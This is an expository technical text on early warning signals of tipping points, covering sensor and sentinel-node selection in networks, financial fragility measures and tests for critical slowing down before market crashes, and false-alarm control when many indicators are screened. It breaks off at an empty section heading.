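Consider three lakes on a river. Each recovers at a rate of 1 and passes on k times its deviation to the next lake:

dx₁/dt = −x₁

dx₂/dt = k·x₁ − x₂

dx₃/dt = k·x₂ − x₃

Let c be the weights of the measurement, which are (0, 0, 1) for someone who records only the lower lake. The record gives cᵀx. Its rate of change is cᵀJx, where J is the Jacobian, and the rate of change of that is cᵀJ²x. Each of these is a weighted sum of the three unknown deviations in x. The Kalman rank test, which *Network Distance-Based Simulated Annealing and Fuzzy Clustering for Sensor Placement* uses to place sensors, stacks each set of weights as a row of a matrix and counts the independent rows to get the rank. The system is observable if the rank equals the number of state variables.

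| Lake measured | Rows cᵀ, cᵀJ, cᵀJ² | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | (0, 0, 1), (0, k, −1), (k², −2k, 1) | 3 |
| Middle | (0, 1, 0), (k, −1, 0), (−2k, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Upper | (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

Only the lower lake reveals all three, because influence runs downstream.

Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2013) developed a way to choose sensors without knowing any of the coefficients. They draw an arrow from each variable to every variable in its equation, so the arrows run against the flow of influence. They then find the strongly connected components, the largest groups in which one can follow arrows from any member to any other. A group that no arrow enters from outside is a root, and the rule is to measure at least one variable in each root. On the river, the only root is the lower lake. They found that in biochemical reaction systems, the sensors chosen this way were sufficient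 as well as necessary.

The rule is of little use in a network where every node can influence every other, because the whole network is then a single root and any node satisfies the rule.

The rule also treats a link as present even if the link is sometimes negligible. *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability* (2018) illustrates this with the Rössler system, three equations that produce chaotic oscillations. Any of the three variables is a suitable sensor according to the rule. But x affects z only in proportion to z itself, which is close to zero most of the time. Without the link between x and z, z is no longer in the root, so it is the wrong variable to measure.

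### Observable in principle

The rank test has a yes-or-no answer, whereas the observability Gramian measures how strongly each deviation shows in the record. It is the matrix

W = ∫ exp(Jᵀt) c cᵀ exp(Jt) dt

with the integral running from zero to infinity. If the system starts at a deviation x₀ and recovers undisturbed, x₀ᵀWx₀ is the squared reading added up over the whole recovery. W solves MᵀW + WM = ccᵀ, where M = −J. This is the Lyapunov equation for the covariance matrix with the measurement in place of the disturbances.

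For a sensor in the lower lake, a deviation of 1 in each lake gives these totals:

| Where the deviation starts | Strong links (k = 1) | Weak links (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower lake | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle lake | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Upper lake | 0.19 | 0.000019 |

The rank is 3 in both columns, but with weak links a deviation of 1 in the upper lake never moves the lower lake by more than 0.003, so almost any instrument error would hide it. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, found that measurement noise creates more uncertainty in some directions of the state space than in others, and that the size of these differences depends strongly on the number of nodes used.

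Functional observability requires only enough information to reconstruct a chosen target, such as one variable or a weighted sum fᵀx. The measurements determine the target if adding fᵀ as an extra row to the Kalman matrix leaves its rank unchanged. For example, measurements from the middle lake determine the state of the upper lake but not the lower one. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) gives conditions of this kind that depend only on the network's links, with algorithms fast enough to place sensors in very large networks. It does not establish how accurate the estimates are when the model is imperfect and the measurements are noisy.

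### Seeing only the slow direction

The natural target for early warning is wᵀx, the weighted sum that behaves like a one-variable system with the slowest recovery rate. If the recovery rates all differ, a measurement with weights c is enough to reconstruct wᵀx whenever cᵀv is not zero, where v is the slow direction. Full observability requires c to have a nonzero product with every eigenvector. For a warning, the observer only needs to see the fluctuations of wᵀx grow, which requires less than reconstructing it.

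Making a system observable and getting an early warning can lead to opposite choices of what to measure. In the lake with two joined basins, total phosphorus is the best observable for a warning, but it does not make the system observable because it contains no information about the difference between the basins.

On the river with weak links, the whole system is observable from the lower lake. But suppose the upper lake nears its threshold and its recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1, with equal, independent disturbances to all three lakes. The upper lake's variance rises tenfold, while the lower lake's rises by less than 0.1%.

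Even so, observability can be a useful guide if little is known besides the network's links. In 2021, Aparicio and colleagues used it to choose sensor species in networks of plants and the animals that pollinate them or spread their seeds. They looked for the smallest set of species from which one could infer changes in all the others. Species more likely to belong to such a set tended to give earlier warning of a collapse. According to *Early warnings for multi-stage transitions in dynamics on networks* (MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda, 2023), these species tended to have few links, and when species collapsed in several stages, the method tended to miss the early losses but correctly predicted the final collapse.

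### Ranking nodes by how they recover

If all the nodes can be recorded for a while, an analyst can estimate the slow direction from those records and then watch only the nodes with the largest entries in it. Ghadami, Chen and Epureanu (2020) do this in *Data-driven identification of reliable sensor species to predict regime shifts*, using a technique engineers use to find how structures vibrate.

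The simplest input is the system's recovery from a deliberate disturbance. When that is impractical, the analyst picks a reference node and calculates its covariance with the later values of every node. Under uncorrelated noise, these covariances fade with increasing delay exactly as the system would recover from a disturbance. The analyst arranges them in a matrix, keeps its strongest patterns, and calculates how those patterns change from one delay to the next. This gives recovery rates and eigenvectors. Unlike principal components, the eigenvectors do not favour nodes merely because they receive stronger disturbances.

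In the chain of four competing species, the slow direction at the threshold was (−0.002, 0.734, −0.661, 0.158). Ghadami and colleagues estimated it before the system had covered a third of the distance from the start of their simulation to the threshold. They correctly ranked species 2 first, species 3 second and species 1 last. Using fewer readings made the estimate less accurate, but the order of the species was still good enough to use.

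Such a ranking shows which nodes to record but doesn't show how to combine them. The slow direction has entries of opposite sign for species 2 and 3, so they nearly cancel when the two species are added. The squared component along the slow direction is 0.005 for their sum, 0.54 for species 2 alone, and 1.95 for their difference.

In a second test, Ghadami and colleagues simulated 400 cases of a harvested population on a grid of 25 patches. Half of the cases approached a collapse. The total biomass in the five patches with the largest entries distinguished the two groups better than the total in any of 200 randomly chosen sets of five. In this system the patches exchange biomass, so they rise and fall together and their changes don't cancel when added. The best patch also ranked first when the researchers had data from only two edges of the grid, but it lay on one of those edges.

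### Weighing growth against uncertainty

A ranking of nodes does not show how many to include, or whether the second adds information beyond the first. *Anticipating regime shifts by mixing early warning signals from different nodes* (Masuda, Aihara and MacLaren, 2024) addresses this with an index for sets of nodes.

The signal is the variance of each node in the set, estimated from L readings and averaged over the n nodes. Let C be the covariance matrix. The expected signal μ is the average of the variances Cᵢᵢ. For independent readings in time, its squared standard error is

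e² = 2/(n²(L − 1)) × (sum of Cᵢⱼ² over all pairs i, j in the set)

The sum includes terms that pair each node with itself and terms that pair it with other nodes. If the nodes fluctuate independently, the terms for different nodes are zero and averaging reduces the error. If the nodes move in unison, those terms are as large as the self-paired ones and averaging does not reduce the error.

The index compares two values of the control parameter, one far from the threshold and one nearer:

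d = |μ₂ − μ₁| / √(e₁² + e₂²)

A large d means that the signal has grown by much more than its uncertainty. For a single node whose variance grows by a factor R, the formula reduces to

d = √((L − 1)/2) × (R − 1)/√(1 + R²)

The value of d depends on the relative growth of the variance, not its size. With 100 readings, the standard error of any single node's variance is 14 per cent of its value, whether the node fluctuates widely or hardly at all. If the variance doubles, d is 3.1, and d cannot exceed 7.0 however much the variance grows.

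Masuda and colleagues first worked out d for two nodes, where node 1 approaches a fold and influences node 2:

| Situation of node 2 | Node 1 alone | Node 2 alone | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from its own threshold | 2.58 | 1.27 | 2.78 |
| Tips together with node 1 | 2.58 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Far from its threshold, with twice the noise | 2.58 | 0.97 | 2.12 |

In the first row, adding a much weaker node slightly improves the signal, because its errors are mostly independent of those of node 1. In the last row, adding node 2 weakens the signal, even though node 2 has the larger variance. Part of this loss occurs because a plain average gives the noisiest node the most weight. If the analyst divided each node's variance by its earlier value before averaging, and knew that value exactly, d would be 2.59 instead of 2.12.

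Three nodes in a chain show that the best set can leave out the best node. The middle node receives input from both neighbours and is the first to tip:

| Noise in the outer nodes | One outer node | Middle node | Both outer nodes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the middle | 3.52 | 4.72 | 4.97 | 6.77 |
| Seven times as strong | 3.49 | 5.49 | 4.93 | 5.10 |
| About a seventh as strong | 4.50 | 4.69 | 6.08 | 4.84 |

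In the bottom row, the middle node is the best single choice, but the two outer nodes together are better than any set that includes it.

### Tests on larger networks

Masuda and colleagues then simulated six networks of 39 to 62 nodes with models of two-state nodes, mutually beneficial species, gene regulation and epidemics. They searched for the sets of one to five nodes with the largest d and measured how consistently the average variance of each set rose before the first node tipped.

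In one example with 50 two-state nodes, the node with the largest d had the third-highest Kendall's τ, and the chosen pair ranked eighth among 1,225 pairs. But the correlation between d and τ was only about 0.45, and using all 50 nodes was better than using any set of up to five. Across the tests, the chosen sets were usually better than random ones, though the advantage shrank as the sets grew. The method did poorly for gene regulation on some networks.

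The main alternative to maximising the index d was to choose the nodes with the largest standard deviation. When all nodes received equal noise, this rule often did as well or slightly better, by at most 0.078 in τ. When the noise and the stress differed between nodes, maximising d usually gave better results, often by a wide margin. Unequal noise seems more realistic for most networks, which favours maximising d.

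These tests favour the index because the researchers calculated d from data about 10 per cent and 90 per cent of the way to the first transition, then measured τ over the same simulations. An observer could not choose nodes this way until the system was close to tipping. The index also partly selected nodes whose variance happened to rise in that simulation. Other pairs of control parameter values worked too, provided they were not too close together and the later one was reasonably near the transition.

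### Transitions in several stages

The nodes of a network often tip in a multistage transition, in which some tip early and the rest follow as conditions worsen further. MacLaren and colleagues studied such transitions in networks where each node has a low state and a high state, and pushes its neighbours towards the high one. As the links strengthen, nodes jump to the high state in batches, with quiet periods between them.

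One study compared nine sets of nodes, including all nodes, only those that had not yet tipped, and five nodes chosen by various rules. One rule, called High Input, selects the five nodes still in the low state whose neighbours' states add up to the highest totals. These nodes have many neighbours, or neighbours that have already tipped. In ten networks with clear stages, each of the five warning signals tested rose more consistently when calculated from the High Input nodes than from all nodes. For the average standard deviation, τ, which measures how consistently the signal rises, was 0.87 for High Input and 0.88 for all the nodes that had not yet tipped.

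High Input requires a map of the network. Choosing the five nodes with the largest standard deviation needs no map and worked about as well when the choice was based on all 250 readings, but it was much less reliable when based on only the first ten.

Nodes that had already tipped, and nodes chosen at random, gave no useful warning. The result for random nodes may be too pessimistic, because the researchers chose a new random set at every step, and differences between successive sets would add variation that a fixed set does not have.

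The best choice reversed when the nodes started in the high state and the links weakened. Nodes with little support from their neighbours then fell first, so the five with the lowest input were among the best sentinels and the five with the highest were useless. MacLaren and colleagues use this to explain why Aparicio and colleagues, who studied collapsing populations, favoured species with few links. To choose sentinels, an observer therefore needs to know which way the system may tip and which nodes have already tipped, as well as how the network is connected.

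### Should the signal include covariances?

Near a threshold, the covariances between nodes grow along with their variances, so including covariances in an early warning signal might add information. Yu, MacLaren and Masuda tested this in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* on 23 networks with four models. They compared four averages of entries from the covariance matrix: the variances of five nodes, all 25 entries for five nodes, five entries from one row, and five entries chosen at random.

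The variances did best in every model. In the model of two-state nodes, τ was 0.15 lower for the average of all 25 entries than for the variances, and about 0.65 lower for the other two averages, which consist mostly of covariances. The differences were smallest in the gene regulation model, at 0.03 and 0.09.

Sampling error is a likely explanation. In Yu and colleagues' formula, the relative error of a covariance estimated from L readings is √((1 + 1/ρ²)/(L − 1)), where ρ is the correlation between the two nodes. With 100 readings and a correlation of 0.2, the error is 51 per cent for the covariance, compared with 14 per cent for a variance.

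Some small networks were exceptions. In a triangle of nodes with a fourth node attached, the set with the largest d included a covariance for 4 of 16 combinations of noise strengths. Yu and colleagues also compared random choices of nodes, and leave open whether covariances would do better if the nodes were chosen carefully.

The average of all 25 entries equals the variance of the five nodes' mean, so the comparison was partly between averaging indicators and averaging data. The simulations had no measurement error, which is what averaging the data reduces most.

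### A random fifth of the nodes

The choice of nodes seems to matter much less for snapshot signals. Bandara and colleagues (August 2026) tested eight rules for choosing sentinels, using only data from far from the threshold:

- random nodes
- nodes with the highest baselines
- nodes with the lowest baselines
- the highest baselines if the system may tip upwards, the lowest if it may tip downwards
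- half with the highest baselines and half with the lowest
- nodes evenly spaced in the ranking of baselines
- nodes with the least relative variation at the start
- nodes with the most relative variation at the start

When the baselines were subtracted, a random 20 per cent of the nodes did almost as well as all of them. No other rule was clearly better than random selection, and no subset clearly outperformed the whole network. The exceptions were rules and signals that performed poorly to begin with, including the spatial variance without subtraction.

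The figure of 20 per cent is an average over 40 networks of very different sizes. The precision of the estimated variance depends mainly on the number of nodes watched, not the fraction. If the nodes were independent, a variance estimated from a fifth of them would have a standard error of about 63 per cent in a network of 29 nodes and about 4 per cent in a network of 6,927.

Choosing nodes at random also works reliably only if many of them take part in the change. If only three of 100 nodes do, a random sample of 20 misses all three about half the time. In these simulations, the resting values of most nodes probably shifted, which would explain why almost any sample showed the trend. Someone looking for slower recovery in a few nodes can't rely on this result.

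### When the choice goes out of date

Sentinels chosen far from the threshold are useful only if the slow direction stays roughly the same. Ghadami and colleagues expect a ranking to remain valid for some time if the system changes smoothly. But they warn that a direction that is not the slowest for most of the system's life can suddenly become unstable. Several directions can also slow down together, so a node with a small entry in the slowest one may still give a useful signal.

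Ranking nodes by slowness also has the same weakness as autocorrelation factors, because it places a node that always recovers slowly above one that is slowing down but still recovers faster.

The index d would reveal the problem sooner because it measures growth instead of slowness. But in a network of 1,000 unaffected nodes, one or two would typically reach d = 3.1 by chance, which is also the value for a node whose variance has doubled.

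In simulated communities of plants and pollinators, Lever and colleagues found that the direction indicated by the fluctuations typically shifted towards the future state when their warning signal began to grow. A direction estimated before that shift could therefore point to the wrong species.

The remedy is to repeat the selection periodically, which requires at least occasional records from the unwatched nodes. After changing sentinels, the analyst also has to recalculate the earlier part of the signal for the new set. Otherwise, replacing a quiet node with a noisy one would look like a rise in variance.

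## What do measures of financial fragility show?

Prices for thousands of financial assets are already on record, so analysts rarely have to choose a few to watch. Instead, they combine many prices into one measure. Most of these measures describe fragility, meaning how easily trouble at one firm causes losses at many. Slow recovery is a separate property that requires different tests.

### How much of the market moves together

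Kritzman, Li and colleagues (2011) introduced the absorption ratio in *Principal Components as a Measure of Systemic Risk* and suggested that investors use it as an early warning signal of market stress. The ratio is the share of the total variance of many assets' returns that a fixed number of principal components accounts for. A return is the percentage change in an asset's price over a day or a month.

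Suppose the returns of ten assets each have a variance of 1, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The first principal component weights all ten equally and has a variance of 1 + 9ρ, out of a total of 10. The absorption ratio with one component is therefore 0.28 if ρ is 0.2 and 0.64 if ρ is 0.6.

The ratio stays the same if the volatility of all returns changes by the same factor. It rises when news that affects every asset becomes more important relative to news about single companies. In the example, a sixfold increase in the variance of the shared news is enough to raise ρ from 0.2 to 0.6, even if prices absorb all news immediately.

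The ratio can also be high when only part of the market moves together. If five of the ten assets had a correlation of 0.9 with each other and all other correlations stayed at 0.2, the ratio would be 0.49, the same as if all ten had a correlation of 0.44 with each other. *How much diversification potential is there in a single market?* (2015) explains that the difference matters because investors can still spread their risk if only a few assets move together, but this becomes much harder if the whole market does.

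The estimate also depends on the length of the record. In *Econometric Measures of Connectedness and Systemic Risk*, Billio, Getmansky and colleagues (2011) analysed monthly returns for hedge funds, banks, brokers and insurers, taking the 25 largest of each, in 36-month windows. Between 1994 and 2008, the first component's share of the variance ranged from 24 to 43 per cent. Random-matrix theory predicts about 7 per cent for 100 independent series over 36 months, so the institutions clearly moved together. The first ten components carried 67 to 83 per cent in the five periods compared, but this is weaker evidence because independent series would give about half. Gospodinov (2017) warns in *Asset Co-movements* that sampling uncertainty can seriously distort apparent changes in how assets move together.

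### Following shocks from firm to firm

Correlation has no direction, so Billio and colleagues also looked for links in which one institution's returns help to predict another's. They fitted the equation

Rᵢ(t+1) = aᵢRᵢ(t) + bᵢⱼRⱼ(t) + noise

where Rᵢ(t) is the return of institution i in month t. If bᵢⱼ differs significantly from zero, j is said to Granger-cause i. This is a statement about prediction, and a third institution that affects j first and i later could produce the same result. Billio and colleagues first divided each return by its estimated volatility at the time, so that turbulent months would not dominate.

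Billio and colleagues measure connectedness as the fraction of possible links that are statistically significant. A group of 100 institutions has 9,900 possible links, and a test at the 5 per cent level would find about 495 of them by chance, so they compare the fraction with simulations. *A Survey of Systemic Risk Analytics*, by Bisias, Flood and colleagues, reports that the fraction rose from 1994 onwards, with peaks in 1998 and in 2007–2009.

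Diebold and Yılmaz (2011), in *On the Network Topology of Variance Decompositions*, use US financial firms' stock prices to measure what fraction of the error in forecasting each firm's volatility comes from shocks to the other firms. Total connectedness is the average of these fractions over all firms.

For example, suppose that 0.4 of any deviation in a firm's volatility carries over to the next day, and another 0.4 spills over to a second firm, which behaves in the same way. Independent shocks with a variance of 1 strike both firms every day. A forecast for firm 1 two days ahead misses three things:

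- tomorrow's shock to firm 1, which adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the variance of the error
- tomorrow's shock to firm 2, which also adds 0.16
- the following day's shock to firm 1, which adds 1

Firm 2 accounts for 0.16 of the 1.32 total, or 12 per cent. By symmetry the share is the same for firm 2, so total connectedness is 12 per cent.

Real shocks often hit several firms at once. For such shocks, Diebold and Yılmaz prefer a version of the calculation that credits each firm with the part of the others' shocks that its own shock predicts, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If the shocks to two firms have a correlation of 0.6 and nothing carries over to the next day, the other firm's share is 0.6²/(1 + 0.6²), or 26 per cent.

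The table applies this version to four pairs of firms and gives the recovery time of the slowest deviation in each.

| Carried over within the firm | Passed to the other firm | Correlation of shocks | Recovery time | Total connectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 days | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.5 days | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 19.5 days | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Less than a day | 26% |

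The pair with the highest connectedness recovers fastest, and the pair that recovers most slowly has no connectedness. A system near a threshold can have slow recovery and high correlation, as the rank-one formula predicts, but a rise in correlation alone is not evidence of slowing down.

### Did fragility rise before crises or during them?

*How much diversification potential is there in a single market?* reports that Kritzman and colleagues found that most financial crises coincided with increases in the absorption ratio. It also describes research by Fenn and colleagues, in which the share of the first component jumped on 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Correlation rose across the whole market, but in reaction to the news.

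The timing is similar in the data of Billio and colleagues. The first component's share peaked in August 1998, during the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and again in October 2008. It had been high from 2002 to 2005 but declined slightly in 2006 and 2007, when a warning would have been most useful.

Moving windows make such peaks likely, because a past crash can keep the absorption ratio high for as long as it remains in the window. Suppose the ten assets with a correlation of 0.2 all fall by three standard deviations in a single month. In a 36-month window, that month raises the ratio from 0.28 to 0.42, and the ratio stays high until the month drops out three years later.

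Later tests of the absorption ratio were not encouraging. Apps (2020), in *Application of the Absorption Ratio to Illustrate Financial Connectedness and Interlinkages*, calculated it for ten European banks and insurers and found no early warning of market turmoil. One component already explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variability, so the ratio had little room to rise further. Civitarese (2016) reports that the ratio helped to predict the VIX, an index of US stock market volatility implied by option prices, but had no strongly significant effect on returns after 2002.

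These measures may be better at identifying which institutions are vulnerable than at predicting when a crisis will begin. In a test described by Bisias and colleagues, Billio's team ranked 100 institutions by each measure and compared the rankings with the institutions' largest losses between July 2007 and December 2008. After the team adjusted for debt, exposure to the main principal components and the number of outgoing Granger links were among the best predictors of an institution's losses, but the number of incoming links was not.

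*Systemic Risk Measurement Stocktake* reaches a similar conclusion for other measures over a longer period, from 1927 to 2023. These include CoVaR, which estimates potential losses when other institutions are in distress. Measures based on share prices predicted which institutions, especially banks, would have low returns and high volatility once a crisis had begun. This can help a regulator decide which banks need more capital, but it does not forecast the crisis itself.

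One reason for poor timing is that markets are often calm before a crisis. Kubitza cites a theory of this "volatility paradox" and proposes measuring how long spillovers of losses persist instead of how large they are. Of the fragility measures described here, this one comes closest to measuring recovery.

Economists have had more success with excess credit, a slowly changing condition that could act as a control parameter. Bisias and colleagues describe a study by Alessi and Detken of 45 booms in asset prices in 18 countries, 29 of which led to weak economic growth. Among 89 indicators, two of the best at identifying those 29 up to six quarters ahead were unusually high levels of private credit and of money in circulation worldwide, relative to economic output. This is weaker evidence than a real forecast, because Alessi and Detken chose the alarm levels using the same booms they tested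 them on. Excess credit also doesn't show how close the economy is to the threshold.

### Looking for slowing down before crashes

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) tested directly for slower recovery in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*. They used daily closing values of the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and of two other US indices and two European indices before the more recent crashes. For each crash, they took the 1,000 trading days before the index peaked, removed the trend, and calculated variance and autocorrelation in windows of 500 days. They then measured the trend in each statistic over the last 250 days.

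Autocorrelation showed little or no upward trend before any of the crashes. Variance rose before all of them, although the statistical support was weaker for some indices. Fast fluctuations grew about as much as slow ones, whereas slowing down should mainly strengthen the slow ones. Before 2008, variance also rose for most of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, with no consistent slowing, so the lack of slowing in the index was not simply a result of averaging across companies.

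Guttal and colleagues infer that crashes are transitions driven by growing noise. They reproduced the pattern in a model with two stable states by raising only the strength of the noise. Crashes can also occur without growing noise. In a model of traders who copy each other's optimism or pessimism, prices collapsed without any consistent trend in variance or autocorrelation across 5,000 simulations.

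Rising variance was an unreliable warning sign of financial crises. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods in which the upward trend in variance was very strong (τ above 0.9), and they count nine as warnings and seven as false alarms. But one of the nine ended more than two years before the 1929 crash, and another began more than four years before the crash of 2000. Only seven of the 16 began within a year before a crisis.

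Some of the rise in variance may also come from the level of the index. Guttal and colleagues appear to have used the index itself instead of its logarithm. If an index doubles while its daily percentage changes stay the same size, the variance of its fluctuations quadruples. This would help explain why they found no strong rise in the variance of returns before some of the same crashes, such as the Dow Jones crash of 2000.

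Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) used logarithms in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* They studied six series before four crises, including the VIX and the TED spread (the interest rate on loans between banks minus the rate on US Treasury bills). They analysed the last 200 trading days before each crisis in 100-day windows, and the last 500 in 250-day windows.

To find out how often chance would produce an equally strong trend, they built 1,000 artificial price series by adding up daily returns drawn at random from the historical record. The table shows the trend in autocorrelation and, in brackets, the share of artificial series with a trend at least as high.

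| Crisis | Series | τ, 100-day windows | τ, 250-day windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday, 1987 | S&P 500 | 0.78 (4.5%) | −0.57 (84%) |
| Asian crisis, 1997 | Hang Seng | −0.29 (67%) | 0.39 (25%) |
| Dot-com crash, 2000 | NASDAQ | −0.67 (90%) | −0.56 (83%) |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | S&P 500 | −0.64 (87%) | −0.56 (83%) |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | TED spread | 0.49 (19%) | −0.38 (70%) |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | VIX | −0.60 (87%) | −0.51 (83%) |

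Only the result for Black Monday is significant at the 5 per cent level, and it reverses with the longer window. Diks and colleagues also tested the standard deviation and mutual information, bringing the total to 36 tests. They found two significant results, about as many as chance alone would produce. The second was a rise in mutual information in the TED spread, which disappeared when they corrected for a change in the shape of the data's distribution.

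The standard deviation came close to significance before the 2000 and 2008 crises, but each time with only one of the two window lengths. Diks and colleagues therefore do not strongly confirm the rising variability that Guttal and colleagues report. They note that differences in the crises, windows and smoothing could explain the discrepancy.

### Why prices may be silent

Traders who could see a price recovering slowly could make money from it. If a share is 5 per cent below its resting value and recovers a tenth of the gap each day, anyone who buys it today can expect to gain about 0.5 per cent by tomorrow. Buyers would push the price up at once, until the expected gain no longer covered their costs and risk. Trading therefore tends to remove the gradual recovery that an early warning signal depends on.

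Asset prices are close to a random walk, in which each change is independent of the one before. Diks and colleagues point out that returns have almost no autocorrelation, while the autocorrelation of the price level is always close to 1. Since it is close to 1 even in quiet times, a rise towards 1 can hardly serve as a warning.

Detrending makes the price level look more informative than it is. Diks and colleagues subtracted a smooth curve that averages over roughly ten days on either side of each day. The next table shows how this changes the lag-1 autocorrelation of a price, calculated for a long record with steady noise.

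| True recovery time | Autocorrelation before detrending | Autocorrelation after detrending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 50 days | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| No recovery (random walk) | 1 | 0.80 |

After detrending, even a complete loss of recovery raises the autocorrelation by only 0.04, less than the standard error of about 0.06 for 100 readings. The autocorrelations that Diks and colleagues measured before Black Monday varied between about 0.7 and 0.9, roughly what a random walk would give. Their negative results, and probably those of Guttal and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence that markets do not slow down, and clearer evidence that detrended daily prices are poorly suited to detecting it.

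Autocorrelation persists in the returns of assets that are hard to trade. Billio and colleagues report an average autocorrelation of 0.14 in the monthly returns of hedge funds, compared with −0.02 for brokers, −0.06 for insurers and −0.09 for banks. They attribute this to assets that rarely trade and to funds that smooth their reported returns. A rise in a fund's autocorrelation could therefore mean that it has bought less tradable assets, rather than that it recovers more slowly. Houses also trade slowly, and Diks and colleagues cite a study by Tan and Cheong that found slowing down in the US housing market before the subprime crisis. Guttal and colleagues question whether such a result would hold with other windows and smoothing.

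The order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell an asset, might be more informative than the price. A large trade uses up the offers closest to the current price, which reduces the book's depth and widens the spread between the best buying and selling prices. Other traders then add new offers. The time until depth and spread return to normal directly measures recovery from a known disturbance. Competition between traders may shorten this time but does not hide it, because depth is not an asset that traders can buy and resell.

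This argument is still theoretical. Guttal and colleagues say that traders most often measure liquidity by the spread between buying and selling prices, but leave its behaviour before crashes to future work. The TED spread is only a loose substitute, since it reflects fear of bank defaults rather than how quickly offers return. Its autocorrelation rose before the 2008 crisis in the shorter windows and fell in the longer ones.

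## How many false alarms come from screening many indicators?

When Diks and colleagues ran 36 tests on market data, they found two significant results, about as many as chance alone would produce. An analyst monitoring a large system might track 50 metrics with four indicators each, which makes 200 tests. If nothing is wrong and each test has a 5 per cent error rate, the analyst should expect ten false alarms. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or 99.996 per cent.

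In practice the tests are correlated. The variance and autocorrelation of a metric are calculated from the same readings, and one disturbance can move many metrics. This does not change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them cluster. Suppose the 200 tests form 20 independent groups of ten, and the tests within a group always agree. The average is still ten false alarms, but the chance of at least one falls to 64 per cent. When any occur, there are about 16 on average. A dozen metrics that raise an alarm together may therefore reflect one chance fluctuation.

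### Overlapping windows

The false alarm rate is 5 per cent only if the analyst knows how large Kendall's τ can become by chance. For 50 windows, the standard trend test treats any τ above 0.16 as a significant rise. That limit is too low when the windows overlap, because their variance drifts smoothly up or down even in a stable system.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, used windows half the length of the record. In their simulations of stable systems, τ was spread evenly across its range, from −1 to 1. If the spread is exactly even, τ exceeds 0.16 in 42 per cent of cases, so 200 tests would give 84 false alarms instead of the ten expected at a 5 per cent error rate. Limiting the error rate to 5 per cent would require a threshold of 0.9.

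Moving the window in larger steps reduces the overlap between windows. Chen and colleagues found that with windows of 120 readings, the standard test was accurate for steps of 50 or 100 readings but not for steps of 10 or 20. But larger steps delay the warning. Their modified test keeps the small steps and widens the expected spread of τ according to the autocorrelation of the windowed values.

No test can make up for too few readings. Chen and colleagues also simulated populations moving towards a threshold. With 2,000 or more readings, τ tended to be positive, but with 200 or fewer it was almost as likely to be negative as positive.

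### Surrogate records

An analyst can also estimate what chance produces by creating surrogates, which are artificial records that resemble the data but come from a stable system. The analyst fits a stationary model, such as an autoregression, to the detrended record, simulates many new records with the model, and analyzes each one in the same way as the real record. The p-value is the share of surrogates with a τ at least as high as the observed value.

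Shuffling the real readings is simpler, but Boettiger and Hastings point out that it destroys their natural autocorrelation. Interpolating to fill gaps, in contrast, adds autocorrelation that the system does not have.

A low p-value means only that a stable system of the fitted kind would rarely produce a trend as strong as the one observed. Chen and colleagues stress that a p-value of 0.1 per cent does not make a transition 99.9 per cent likely. Other systems without a threshold might produce the same trend often. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) describes classes of systems that always show warning signals without a critical transition. Real changes in load can also cause alarms.

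Masuda addresses one such case by fitting the variance with both a straight line and a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a threshold. The method raises an alarm only if the curve fits much better than the line at three consecutive steps. In 100 simulations with steadily growing noise and no threshold, τ averaged 0.87, but the method gave no false alarms. In the other simulations, it detected 93 to 100 per cent of transitions.

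Even with no false alarms in 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, which would give one or two false alarms among 50 metrics. The test also favoured the method because the variance rose linearly. A variance that steepened for reasons other than an approaching transition would be harder to dismiss.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 200 tests and a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm, each p-value must be below 0.00025. This works no matter how the tests depend on each other, but it requires at least 4,000 surrogates, since 1,000 surrogates cannot give a p-value much below 0.001.

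A less strict method uses the distribution of the largest statistic. The analyst simulates all 50 metrics together so that the surrogates keep the correlations between them, then puts the 200 statistics from each simulation on a common scale and records the largest. A statistic from the real data is significant only if it exceeds 95 per cent of these maxima. In the example with 20 groups, this corresponds to a p-value threshold of 0.0026, ten times the Bonferroni limit. However, the method needs a realistic joint model of all 50 metrics, which is hard to fit.

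The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no greater than 0.05 × rank/200. That result and all those before it count as alarms. The usual guarantee, that the false discovery rate stays at or below 5%, covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence.

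All these corrections miss some real signals. Suppose 20 of the 200 tests contain a real signal that raises the test statistic by three standard errors, and all tests are independent.

| Rule | Real signals found, out of 20 | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18 | 9 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 12 | 0.6 |
| Bonferroni | 6 | 0.05 |

Benjamini-Hochberg loses most of its advantage over Bonferroni if only one or two tests contain a signal.

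Both procedures identify which metrics have changed. An operator may only need to know whether the system as a whole is changing, which requires less evidence. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, note that a single global alarm can combine moderate evidence from many streams of data and so go off sooner. For example, testing the average autocorrelation of all 50 metrics requires only one test, though averaging can dilute a signal present in only a few of them.

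### Continuous monitoring

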